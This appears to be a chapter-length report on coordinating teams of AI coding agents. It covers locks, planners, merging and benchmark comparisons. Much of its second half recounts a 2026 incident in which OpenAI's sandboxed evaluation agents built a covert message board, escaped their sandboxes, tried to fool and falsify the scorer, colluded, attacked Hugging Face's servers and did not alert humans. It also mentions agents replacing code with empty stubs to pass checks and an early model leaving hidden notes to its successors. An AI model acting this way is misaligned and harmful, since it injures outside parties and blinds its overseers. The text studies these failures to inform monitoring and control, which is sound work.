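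Telling the agents to check first wouldn't help, because both of them did. The check and the claim have to be a single atomic operation, so that no other agent can act between them. In Carlini's project, an agent claims a task by pushing a small text file, such as `current_tasks/parse_if_statement.txt`, to the shared repository. Git accepts an ordinary push only if it builds on the latest commit in that repository. If A's push arrives first, git rejects B's. B then has to fetch the latest version, finds A's file in it, and chooses another task.

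Each lock file should name its owner, because if agents A and B pushed lock files with identical text, git would merge them without reporting a conflict, and B might proceed as if it held the lock. The lock prevents only duplicate work, so A and B can still make incompatible changes to the same function while working on different tasks.

### Locks that nobody releases

When one of Carlini's agents finishes a task, it merges the other agents' changes into its copy, pushes the result and deletes its lock file. If it crashes before deleting the file, every later session starts in a fresh environment, sees the file, assumes another agent is working on that task, and picks a different one. If 1% of 2,000 sessions ended this way, 20 tasks would stay blocked until somebody noticed.

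Locks are commonly set to expire, for example after 30 minutes unless the owner renews them, so that an agent that has stopped working doesn't hold a task indefinitely. But if agent A is only slow, its lock can expire while it is still working, and agent B may start the same task. The scaffold can handle this by numbering the claims. If A holds claim 1 and B then receives claim 2, the scaffold rejects anything submitted under claim 1. A's work is wasted, but it can't overwrite B's.

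Wilson Lin describes Cursor's experiments with locks in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. Agents with equal roles first claimed tasks in a shared file protected by a lock. Some agents held the lock too long or never released it, some failed while holding it, and some changed the file without taking it. Even when locking worked, 20 agents accomplished about as much as two or three.

The scope of the lock probably made the difference. Each of Carlini's locks covered one task, so an abandoned lock blocked only that task. Cursor's lock covered a file that every agent needed, so an agent that failed to release it could block all the others.

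Cursor then let agents read the file freely and rejected a write only if the file had changed since the agent read it, much as git does with a push. This was more reliable, but the agents still chose small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the difficult parts. Locks can prevent agents from duplicating each other's work, but they don't ensure that any agent takes on the difficult tasks.

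### Three large projects

Three projects from 2026 have detailed accounts by the people who ran them. The first is Carlini's compiler. The second is FastRender, a web browser that Cursor's agents wrote. Willison (2026) interviews its engineer in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*. The third is a new version of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust in May.

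| | C compiler | FastRender | Bun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.1, then GPT-5.2 | Claude Fable 5, before its release |
| Agents at once | 16 | About 2,000 at the peak | About 64 at the peak |
| Duration | Two weeks | About a week for the longest run | 11 days |
| Cost | Just under $20,000 | No dollar figure published | About $165,000 at API prices |
| Code written | 100,000 lines | Over 1 million lines | About 1 million lines |
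| Human role | Designed the tests and the scaffold | Wrote the instructions but could not steer a run | Planned the work, monitored it and changed the procedure |
| Result | Builds Linux, with some help from an older compiler | Displays real web pages, with JavaScript switched off | Passed its full test suite and went into use |

The compiler can build the Linux kernel for three kinds of processor and passes 99% of most compiler test suites. However, it uses GCC, an established compiler, for one stage of starting Linux on x86 processors. It also produces less efficient programs than GCC, even when GCC's optimisations are off. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, a compiler expert, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

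FastRender could display GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN, though slowly. Goldman (2026) reported in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI to build* that Cursor never meant it for public use and that the company's chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote that it "kind of works".

The port of Bun is the strongest result. The new version passed every existing test on six platforms, and Sumner says nobody skipped or deleted any. He lists 19 known regressions, all since fixed, and Claude Code has run on the new version since June. He estimates that the port would have taken three engineers about a year. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so his estimate deserves some caution, but the tests were written before the port.

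In these three projects, the results were better where the agents could check their work more precisely. Bun's agents had a working original of every file and a test suite that makes more than a million checks. The compiler's agents had standard test suites and could compare their output with GCC's. FastRender's agents had written web standards and screenshots. Three projects can only suggest a pattern, though, and they used different models. None of them included a controlled comparison with a single agent. Lin explains in *Towards self-driving codebases* that he started the browser with one agent and later judged that one would be far too slow to build a complete version, but he had changed the models and the scaffold in the meantime. The projects therefore show that a large team of agents can do a great deal of work, but not how much it gains over one agent with more time.

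The people in charge planned and adjusted how the agents worked. Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude before the agents wrote any code. When something went wrong, he changed the procedure and left the code to the agents. Once a run had begun, Lin could only stop it, so he corrected his instructions between runs. With one early set of instructions, the agents built a simple browser whose design could not be extended into a full one.

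According to Cursor's *Expanding our long-running agents research preview* (2026), the agent in its commercial version proposes a plan and waits for a person to approve it before starting, because a slightly wrong assumption can ruin a long run. Cursor and a customer describe runs of 25 to 52 hours.

### Dividing the work

While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each of Carlini's agents could work on a different one. Then they tried to compile the Linux kernel, which was in effect one enormous test. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents were no more useful than one.

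Carlini solved this by having GCC compile most of the kernel's files and the new compiler only a random selection. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault lay in the files the new compiler had compiled. Each agent had a different selection, so the agents found different bugs. Some bugs appeared only when the new compiler compiled two particular files together, and the agents needed a further search to find those pairs.

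At Cursor, agents called planners divide the work. Lin describes a root planner that is responsible for the whole goal and writes no code. It creates tasks and can pass part of the project to a subplanner, which can do the same. A worker takes one task, completes it on its own copy of the repository, and doesn't communicate with other workers. It then sends the planner a report of what it did, where it departed from the task, and any concerns. The report can record reasons that a commit would leave out, but only the planner that assigned the task receives it.

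An earlier version gave one agent nearly all these jobs, including planning, reviewing and merging. It paused at random, did work it should have delegated, and declared the project complete when it wasn't. Splitting the planning helped. During a demonstration for Willison, one machine had nine planners and 111 tasks in progress. Lin told him that most commits caused no merge conflicts because the planners kept the tasks separate.

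Some tasks still depended on each other. One agent added an existing JavaScript engine, QuickJS, rather than wait for other agents to finish writing the project's own engine. It intended to remove QuickJS later. Lin could explain this odd choice only because the agent had mentioned its reason.

### Merging and checking the results

Separate copies of the repository protect agents from each other's unfinished work, but they take up disk space. Bun's repository was too big to give every agent its own copy, so Sumner started with agents sharing a folder. About two minutes into the main translation, one agent ran `git stash`, which sets aside all uncommitted changes to the tracked files in a folder, no matter who made them. Another ran `git stash pop`, which brings them back. Then an agent ran `git reset --hard`, which discards them. Sumner banned these commands and later split the agents among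 four copies of the repository, 16 to each.

Cursor's workers had their own copies but still had to merge their changes into one shared version. At first an agent called the integrator checked and merged everything. With hundreds of workers it became a bottleneck, so Cursor removed it and let the workers resolve conflicts themselves.

Lin also stopped requiring every commit to be free of errors, because under that rule a single typo could draw many agents away from their tasks to fix it, and they overwrote each other's repairs. At 1,000 commits an hour, roughly Cursor's peak, a 1% error rate would produce ten errors an hour. If every agent stopped for six minutes to deal with each one, no time would be left for other work. Cursor accepted a small, steady number of errors and suggests having an agent clean up a separate copy before release.

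Carlini made the opposite choice. Near the end of his project, new features kept breaking old ones, so he added automatic tests and stricter rules to stop commits that broke existing code. A pause for repairs delays much less work with 16 agents than with hundreds, so both choices may have been right.

In the Bun project, two reviewers checked each change before another agent applied their corrections. Each reviewer saw only the changed lines, not the writing agent's reasons for them, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. In one case, a reviewer noticed that code which had compiled without errors would release a piece of memory while another part of the program still needed it, and then release it a second time.

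The reviewers also helped prevent a kind of cheating. When Sumner asked the agents to make every part of the program compile, some replaced the faulty functions with empty ones and wrote long comments defending these workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

### Pairs of agents against single agents

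*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides the controlled comparison that the large projects lack. Each of its 652 tasks requires two features that affect the same part of a program, such as two features that both change how it saves images.

In the paired condition, each agent sees only its own feature and works on its own copy of the code. The agents can message each other at any time, and a message appears in the recipient's next prompt. When both agents have finished, the researchers merge the two sets of changes and run the tests for both features. In the solo condition, one agent builds both features.

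Pairs of agents running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in only about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent. Across the five models tested, the success rate of pairs was 30% lower on average. The gap was widest for tasks of medium difficulty. Pairs can probably complete very easy tasks despite poor coordination, while a single agent fails at the hardest ones anyway.

Messages between agents reduced merge conflicts but did not raise the success rate. This can happen because git compares only text. If agent A announces that it is editing lines 40 to 60 and agent B stays away from them, the two patches merge cleanly, even though B's code may still rely on what those lines used to do.

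The agents also communicated badly. They left questions unanswered, sent information too late to be useful and flooded each other with status updates. Some promised to do one thing and did another, while others misunderstood their partner's plans. Khatua and colleagues found that pairs rarely negotiated or divided the work sensibly.

These tasks are close to a worst case for a team. Even the researchers' own solutions to the two features conflicted in 77.3% of the tasks, so a good planner would give both features to the same agent. The paired agents also never saw the merged code, whereas Carlini's agents merged each other's changes as they worked. He reports that conflicts were frequent but that Claude could usually resolve them. The models in the experiment date from 2025, and later ones may cooperate better. Still, the experiment shows convincingly that splitting closely connected work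 can do more harm than good, even when the agents can talk.

### When coordination costs more than it gains

Waiting is the easiest drawback to calculate. Suppose a task takes w minutes of independent work and h minutes during which the agent holds a lock that all the agents need. An agent working alone finishes a task every w + h minutes. A team of any size finishes at most one every h minutes, because only one agent can hold the lock at a time. A team can therefore produce at most (w + h)/h times as much as one agent. If Cursor's 20 agents produced only as much as 2.5 agents for this reason, they held the lock for 40% of the working time on each task. To keep all 20 busy, that share could be no more than 5%.

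Messages become expensive in a different way, because the number of possible conversations grows faster than the team. If each of n agents spends a fraction c of its time on each colleague, the team does as much useful work as n(1 − c(n − 1)) agents working without interruption. With c at 2%, the result is:

| Agents in the team | Useful work, measured in uninterrupted agents |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
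| 10 | 8.2 |
| 25 | 13 |
| 40 | 8.8 |
| 50 | 1 |

The 2% figure is invented, and real agents wouldn't write to every colleague equally. Under these assumptions, a team of about 25 would get the most done, and a team of 50 would do no more than a single agent.

A planner avoids this growth because each worker deals with one assignment and one report, no matter how large the team is. The planner's time then limits the size of the team. If each task takes 30 minutes and the planner needs two minutes to read a report and assign the next task, one planner can keep 15 workers busy. In the demonstration Willison saw, each planner had about 12 tasks in progress. But workers can't warn each other about changes, so the arrangement works only if the planner has divided the project well.

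Every new agent also has to learn about the project. Carlini's sessions averaged about a million input tokens and $10 each, and he had the agents keep progress files because they otherwise spent a long time finding their way around. A single agent that keeps its context has to relearn the project less often.

A team is therefore most useful when the tasks are large enough to justify the learning, each has its own test, and few of them touch the same code. If two features depend on each other at every step, one agent should build both.

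### Workspaces that outlast the team

Claude Code's teams last only as long as the session that started them. A user can resume the lead's conversation, but the teammates are gone, along with anything that only their contexts contained. Anthropic's documentation, which Wang quotes, warns that the lead may send messages to teammates that no longer exist. In recent versions the task list stays on disk for 30 days by default, so the resumed lead can still see which tasks are open. According to Wang, the team's messages do not survive the session, so an operator can't review them later.

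In *Agent Team Work Zone*, Wang tries to fix this with ordinary files. Every agent has a folder inside the project, called a workstation. A teammate's workstation contains a description of its role, its current understanding of the work, its finished and remaining tasks, and a separate file of commitments. Other agents don't edit these files. They send reports to shared folders, and the system archives the messages once the agents have dealt with them. Wang thinks a good report is also a prompt, so it should include what happened, what the sender tried, what the recipient should do next and where the files are.

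The agents save their state to these files from time to time. After an interruption, the user gives one command, and a new team reads the files and continues the work. Wang says this rebuilds the team rather than preserving it, because the new agents know only what the old ones wrote down. For example, if an agent promises another agent to keep an old function but its process stops before it records the promise, its replacement may delete the function.

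The workstation has two advantages over a single agent's progress file. Agents can't overwrite each other's notes, and the separate file for commitments gives them a reason to record their commitments, which code and task lists usually omit. The user can also open every file.

Wang reports no benchmarks and no user study. The only evidence that the system works is that Wang developed it with teams of agents that were using it, and repaired faults as they came up. This shows that the design can run, but Wang, as its developer, also knows what to do when it fails. A proper test would stop many identical teams halfway through a project, restart some with their workstations and others with only the repository and task list, and count how many open commitments each group kept.

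## The message board that OpenAI's isolated agents built in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep apart, whereas Carlini and Cursor had deliberately given their teams a shared workspace. Each OpenAI agent worked on a test of hacking skill in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without open access to the internet. But the agents could all install software from the same package repository, and they used it as a message board. About 1,200 of them used the board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

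Most of the public evidence comes from two investigations published on 26 August. One is a technical report by OpenAI. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes what researchers from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found in the agents' messages and transcripts.

### A note asking for a missing file

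The repository ran on Artifactory, a commercial product that OpenAI hosted itself only so that agents could install packages without contacting public websites. The agents shared a login, and Artifactory did not separate one user's activity from another's, so any agent could leave a file there for the others to read.

On 12 May an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It reasoned that an agent in another sandbox might have the file, and left a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" It considered an answer unlikely. OpenAI's staff sometimes set impossible tasks by mistake. An OpenAI researcher admitted at a security conference that in one case the team "accidentally forgot to upload the file" that an agent needed, according to SC Media's *OpenAI reveals agents planned ‘collective attacks’ via secret ‘message board’* (2026).

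The next day, other agents exploring Artifactory found such notes and began to leave their own. The shared login allowed this, so they didn't have to break any security control. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory, partly by using information from the board. A month later, agents gained administrator rights over Artifactory.

OpenAI's staff saw parts of this as it happened. An internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, responders traced a security alert to agents that were using Artifactory as an improvised message board, and the staff on call advised that the evaluation could continue. On 4 July, the agents' traffic overloaded Artifactory and it stopped working. The responders found that agents had taken it over. But the internal team's findings from May had not reached the leaders responsible for the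 response, who, OpenAI acknowledges, did not know about the board or understand why it mattered.

### The wipe and the second board

OpenAI brought a rebuilt Artifactory online on 6 July, with the shared login removed from new work and the known weaknesses blocked. As a side effect, the rebuild deleted every message. Cybersecurity evaluations started again the next day.

The main benchmark was ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks. In each task, the agent receives a program with a known flaw and must exploit it to obtain a secret string, called a flag. One agent, which later named itself PHASEONE10841 after its task, received a program whose flaw could not reveal anything because the program discarded the affected output. While looking for another route, the agent discovered that it could create directories in Artifactory's cache using only the permissions it needed to install packages. Other agents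 could see the directories' names.

Seven hours later, at about 23:00 UTC on 8 July, it created a directory called `zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA`. "No consumer" meant that no other part of the program used the flawed output. The usual tool for listing the cache sorted names in reverse alphabetical order, so the "zz" prefix meant that an agent looking for packages would see the messages first.

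Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. A smaller board had appeared in another part of Artifactory earlier that day, and PHASEONE10841 didn't know about it. Agents had therefore created at least three message boards in two months, two of them on the same day.

### Names, replies and files in pieces

The agents had no mail program or task list, so they built the equivalents out of directory names. Wijk and colleagues sorted the board's entries for 7 to 13 July by type:

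| Type | Number |
|---|---|
| Information and ideas | 37,386 messages |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 messages |
| Results | 6,716 messages |
| Coordination, such as claiming a task or asking others to wait | 3,810 messages |
| Automatic logs | 3,115 messages |
| Files | 5,161 files |

Agents usually chose names based on their task numbers, so two agents with the same task could recognise each other. They often named the sender and recipient in a message and ended it with the label the answer should carry. For example, an agent called 9180 asked LIBRAW42535 for help and requested a reply under `zzANSWER9180`, and the answer began with that label. Any other agent that listed the directory could follow the exchange.

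Files were harder to post because a directory name can hold only a short text. An agent converted a file into text, cut the text into numbered pieces and created a directory for each piece. The full collection contains 5,855 identified files in 1,048,169 pieces, an average of 179 pieces per file. Wijk and colleagues could decode 4,489 of the files. The other 23% were incomplete or corrupted.

The board soon became crowded. On the evening of 9 July, one agent created a personal mailbox, a directory where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later, agent 23619E had trouble with the number of entries at the top level and apparently came up with the same idea independently. It told its peers how to use its mailbox, then tried to send a message to agent 23619B, which did not have a mailbox yet. 23619B later wrote to 23619E's mailbox and created its own. By the next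 day, other agents were copying the convention from mailboxes they had seen. One mailbox eventually held 124 entries.

### Holds, vetoes and signatures

Agents used words such as HOLD, GO, VETO and STOP to avoid interfering with each other. In one team, only agent B was allowed to write a certain file to the cache. The file disappeared, and B didn't respond. Agent D had a copy but hesitated to break the rule. It looked for a precedent and found that another agent had once waited for a set time before stepping in, so it announced a countdown. No agent vetoed the plan, and D restored the file. When B returned, it thanked D and let D take over writing the file. The team had created something like a lock that expires, but it worked only if the agents chose to respect it.

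A veto also stopped at least one harmful act. An agent had found email credentials in a system that agents had broken into, and asked on the board whether to email a researcher to request access to a private dataset. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering, and the first agent complied. In other cases, the chance to veto was a formality. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a riskier proposal, received none and went ahead.

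Since anybody could post under any name, an order could come from an impostor. On 13 July an agent reported that it had accidentally impersonated another and triggered an action. Agents then began to sign messages. Each signing agent published a public key under its name and added to its later messages a code that only the holder of the matching private key could produce. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and signed 429 messages. A valid signature showed that a message came from the agent that had first claimed the name, but not that the order in it was sensible. At least one agent appears to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

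### From PHASEONE10841 to PHASEONE[big]

On the morning of 9 July, about ten hours after the first message, a new agent introduced itself as PHASEONE[big] (OpenAI withheld the second half of the name). It had the same task as PHASEONE10841 but a much larger remaining budget, and it asked for the older agent's full notes.

PHASEONE10841 reasoned that the newcomer could take over the research. It compressed its findings and a description of current projects into a file, which it posted in pieces. It also sent a short account of the main problem. The agents already knew how to produce their flags without exploiting the intended flaw, but could not use them because the scorer was "STRICT_CAUSAL", meaning it would check how they had obtained them.

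PHASEONE[big] used the dossier as a successor should. It read that its predecessor had already inspected some of the source code, so it decided not to inspect that code again. It also learned what other agents were investigating. This saved work, but only because PHASEONE[big] accepted conclusions without checking them, and the one about the scorer was false.

The two agents overlapped, so the successor could have asked PHASEONE10841 about anything unclear in the dossier. PHASEONE10841 was still running that afternoon, when it tested a tool that another agent had posted. Progress files don't offer this advantage, and session 13 in the earlier example of the "New chat" button could not question its predecessor.

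PHASEONE[big] then divided the problem into several lines of research and sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it issued about 10% of all assignments on the board during its active periods. The share was nearer 20% on 9 July and had fallen to about 5% by 11 July, when other coordinators were more active. Many recipients passed on parts of their assignments. The investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work from PHASEONE[big], directly or through other agents. Because the sample was small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 48%.

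These numbers measure reach, not effect. Many agents were working on the same projects before PHASEONE[big] assigned them, and might have continued without it.

One project does show what the delegation added. An agent's run ended when it submitted an answer, so no agent could observe the scorer directly. An agent called 49903 proposed leaving behind a script that would report to the board after submission. Several agents tried this on 9 July, with little result, and interest faded. PHASEONE[big] read their reports and assigned the project new owners, who recruited agents with little budget left. Early on 11 July one recruit, with technical help from at least half a dozen others, sent back the beginning of the command that ran the scorer. By then the project had passed through several owners, and some of the agents that had contributed to it had stopped running.

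The board also preserved failures, which git histories usually lose. Agent 53927 volunteered to test whether it could force its own sandbox to restart, announced the experiment and never returned. Within minutes, other agents posted that the damage was permanent and that nobody should repeat the test. PHASEONE[big] also told agents to report negative results.

### A shared mistake about the scorer

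Within an hour of the first message, an agent posted its guess about how ExploitGym generates flags, and another later confirmed it. Any agent could then produce its own flag without solving the task. But some agents had read the ExploitGym paper, which describes a second check on whether the agent used the intended flaw. They concluded that a model would read their transcripts and fail them. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its flag without using the intended flaw, and warned newcomers not to look.

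OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it already had. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days trying to replace the target programs, falsify their own records or interfere with the grading to get past a check that didn't exist. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concludes that these efforts didn't improve their scores.

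The agents had taken this belief from the same paper or from each other, so the number who held it added almost nothing to the evidence for it. The dossier passed it on as settled. The agents couldn't correct it through normal experience either, because an agent that submitted its flag stopped running before it could tell the others whether it had passed. The scripts that reported after submission were a sensible attempt to fill this gap, but Wijk and colleagues found no case in which one reported a pass or a fail.

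### Duplicated work and broken holds

PHASEONE[big] complained of "too many duplicate efforts". At least three agents found ways to falsify the output of their own commands before GSTX[big] did, but GSTX[big]'s method spread to the rest of the board. GSTX[big] had posted ready-made code with instructions, and the two earlier agents whose runs continued apparently had not. This may be why agents ignored the earlier discoveries, although Wijk and colleagues caution that errors in their reconstructed timestamps could also explain why those discoveries appear to come first.

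Agents sometimes drew confident conclusions from very little evidence. When sandboxes restarted in waves, one agent announced a pattern, predicted the next wave and told a team to prepare for it. The prediction was wrong, and other agents quickly rejected it.

Holds often failed too. One agent discovered that somebody had changed a shared repository despite its HOLD, so its planned job would run the wrong code. Another complained that an agent called OURC817C had ignored its requests to pause, and that the many Hugging Face servers OURC817C controlled were blocking its queue. Artifactory did not enforce holds, so a single agent that missed or ignored the message could defeat a hold that all the others obeyed.

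Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached some milestones that even a very long-lived single agent probably would not have reached. The best example is the experiments that risked destroying the agent running them, because a lone agent can't learn from its own termination. But the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer during the study period, and the investigators can't tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

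### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack began with an idea that PHASEONE10841 had left unfinished. On 9 July it had found a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that might contain useful records of other agents' attempts, and it asked on the board whether anyone had credentials. About a day later, an agent called 38148c found and posted working credentials that users had accidentally exposed on the internet.

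Early on 11 July the same agent found a way to make a Hugging Face server disclose private data. After another agent reproduced the method and posted it, hundreds of agents left their other projects. That afternoon an agent called JAN183411 ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers and became one of several coordinators that divided the others into "lanes". Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the time took part, some only briefly. At the peak, about 60% of the board's messages and files concerned the attack. According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 production servers, gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories.

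Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators ranked as the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended their runs, but don't know why. Activity had already fallen sharply when Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

OpenAI had still not connected these events when Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it. Meanwhile, agents broke further into OpenAI's own research systems, setting off an alert on 19 July. The same day, agents running on a different internal model found secret keys and code that earlier agents had left in readable parts of the cache, and used them to regain administrator rights. One model's agents had gained an ability from another's through the cache, without any arrangement between them. On 20 July, OpenAI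 linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack, and it announced this the next day.

### Impossible tasks and long runs

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that some model had solved.

Some of the 198 tasks may be solvable, but the benchmark's creators estimate that agents cannot solve 30–40% of the benchmark's tasks through the intended flaw. An agent stuck on such a task had no honest way to succeed. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up, and Artifactory was one of the few things they could reach as they kept searching. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to find and use the board, so part of the effect of impossible tasks may come from how long agents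 worked on them. Either way, developers can reduce the pressure on agents by removing broken tasks and letting agents report that a task can't be solved.

### Why agents helped each other

Wijk and colleagues had a model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and label each agent's stated reasons for joining, with more than one allowed per agent.

| Stated reason | Agents out of 100 |
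|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Restarting the target program | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

Most agents, then, joined because they expected to find something useful for their own task. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely, but the order of the reasons fits the quotations they published.

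Agents on the board sometimes acted in ways that self-interest doesn't explain. They posted discoveries that did nothing for their own tasks, and some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own runs. An agent called KAM1196A promised to disable its own target program so that the others could see whether a modified copy would replace it, then tried to delay by two hours. Because the promise was on the board, another agent could remind KAM1196A of it. That agent argued that KAM1196A was already poisoned and so had little to lose, while the result could save hundreds of others. KAM1196A appears to have gone ahead, citing fairness and the value to the group.

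Many agents also wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Very few held back because of such doubts. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it did. Some agents said they had no way to alert one. Others raised their concerns on the message board and treated the answer they got there as authoritative.

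Training may partly explain this. OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents when it gives them a tool to do so, and it had trained the main model in the incident specifically for persistence and collaboration. That model, which OpenAI never intended to release, ran about 95% of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol ran the rest. An agent that has learned to accept tasks from agents it is meant to work with may also accept them from unknown agents on an unauthorised board. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's system because it had no permission, until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

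### Why deleting the messages was not enough

OpenAI searched old training runs for the origin of the habit and found rare cases in which agents without the collaboration tool had left notes in shared infrastructure, often as their own external memory or to test the system. When other agents found the notes, some inferred that other agents were present and began to write back. OpenAI believes that the behaviour generalised from training with the official tool, where cooperation helps, and that later training reinforced it. Over one training run that contributed to the main model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

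If this is right, rebuilding Artifactory removed the notes but left the tendency to write them, which was in the model's weights. The main model had trained while the first board existed. Two days after the wipe, its agents were communicating again through a method that didn't depend on the old login or files.

Evidence from outside the incident also suggests a general tendency to improvise message boards. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts on an old German-language wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents were supposed to have read-only internet access, but they used the wiki to share answers. The outside researchers who found the posts think these were different agents from those that attacked Hugging Face. The researchers could see only the messages, and the agents' claims about their origin are weak evidence.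 However, OpenAI staff also told Wijk and colleagues that the company's models had been improvising message boards since at least May.

The link to multi-agent training is less certain. OpenAI has published no comparison with a similar model that never trained with the collaboration tool. A capable model might work out on its own that a shared directory can carry messages, and PHASEONE10841's reasoning reads like a fresh discovery. Both explanations could be true, since training could make the idea more likely to occur to the agent and to seem acceptable.

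### What the independent investigators could see

Wijk and colleagues could not test this explanation because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the role of training from their inquiry. They spent six days at OpenAI. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all their data came from 7 July or later, so they did not examine the boards of May and June or the later intrusion into OpenAI's systems. They also could not run the main model, because OpenAI had closed off access to it.

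The investigators' record of the period is good but incomplete. OpenAI gave them about 1.2 million entries from the main board and about 1,300 transcripts. To estimate what was missing, they searched for the agents that had written 100 randomly chosen messages. They found the exact action for 93, and a likely author for six more. But many transcripts lacked some activity, often because a sandbox had restarted, and agents had also communicated in other places. In at least 96 transcripts, agents had falsified the output of some commands. All the cases the investigators found were obvious small tests, but more skilful falsification would have been harder to detect. Nearly all the agents' reasoning about tampering concerned the automatic scorer rather than human readers.

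No person could read this much text in six days, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also run about 5% of the agents. They caught it making errors and noticed that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. They warn that it may have made the agents seem better coordinated or less deceptive than they were, and they can't rule out that it misled them deliberately. The message counts and published quotations are therefore more reliable than the accounts of how projects developed, including parts of PHASEONE[big]'s story. OpenAI was also allowed to remove confidential information before publication, though the investigators say they point out any removal that was important to their conclusions.

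Outsiders have since obtained longer access. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November, including METR and Apollo Research. Apollo will have a team of six inside the company for four months to assess several questions, including whether training encouraged models to work against their developers. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

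### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI stopped the main model, locked its weights, and removed Artifactory from the research environment. It now restricts network access in several independent ways, so an agent that gets past one barrier should meet another. To address the behavior itself, OpenAI also plans to train models to be more careful with messages that arrive through unverified channels.

OpenAI is extending its monitoring of chains of thought, the reasoning that models write before they act. It says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about the board and cheating. Monitoring would work less well on a model that kept such plans out of its written reasoning.

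Someone also has to act on an alert. In June the responders found the message board but let the evaluation continue. Under OpenAI's new procedure, staff who receive a severe alert should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That rule would probably have stopped the ExploitGym run on 27 June, eleven days before PHASEONE10841 asked for help.

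## Hidden and planted content in permitted stores

OpenAI's agents used a package repository as a message board, although nobody had built it for that purpose. Operators can also lose control of a store that works as designed. Memory files and shared folders are meant to carry text between sessions, and they can carry harmful text as easily as useful text. A store may contain too much text for anyone to read, and an outsider may plant an instruction in it. An agent may disguise a message as ordinary prose, or agents may pass each other state in a form that people cannot read.

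### Text that nobody reads

Teams of agents write much more than their operators can read. In *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), agents worked on problems from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition. A single agent running on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, wrote about 14,700 tokens per problem. A team of three specialists and a fourth agent that combined their answers wrote about 53,900. At 60 to 80 words per 100 tokens, that is at least 32,000 words, which would take more than two hours to read.

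An operator can instead read a random sample. If the sample is a fraction f of the messages, and k messages in the whole store would each reveal a problem, the chance of seeing at least one of them is 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ. A reviewer who reads 1% has a 63% chance of noticing a conversation of 100 suspicious messages, but only a 1% chance of noticing a single planted instruction. A model can read every message, but it also makes mistakes, as the investigators of OpenAI's message board found.

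An agent can also leave messages for its successors in a store that no human reads. In 2025 the safety organisation Apollo Research tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, using system prompts that invited the model to reason about sabotage and deception. According to Anthropic's system card, a report on the model's tests, as quoted in the LessWrong post *notes on claude 4 system card*, the model sometimes tried to write self-propagating worms, fabricated legal documents and left hidden notes to future instances of itself, all to undermine its developers' intentions. Apollo thought these attempts would probably not have worked in practice, but Fortune (2025) reported that it still advised Anthropic not to deploy that version.

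Anthropic's own tests found less cause for concern. In the passage that Gruber (2025) quotes from the same card, Anthropic reports little evidence of systematic deception in any version it tested, and does not believe that Claude Opus 4 was acting on a goal or plan that Anthropic couldn't readily observe. This is compatible with Apollo's finding, which showed what an early version would do when a prompt led it in that direction, not how often it would do so unprompted. Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk also focuses on Claude Opus 4 and sets out when its analysis would cover a later model.

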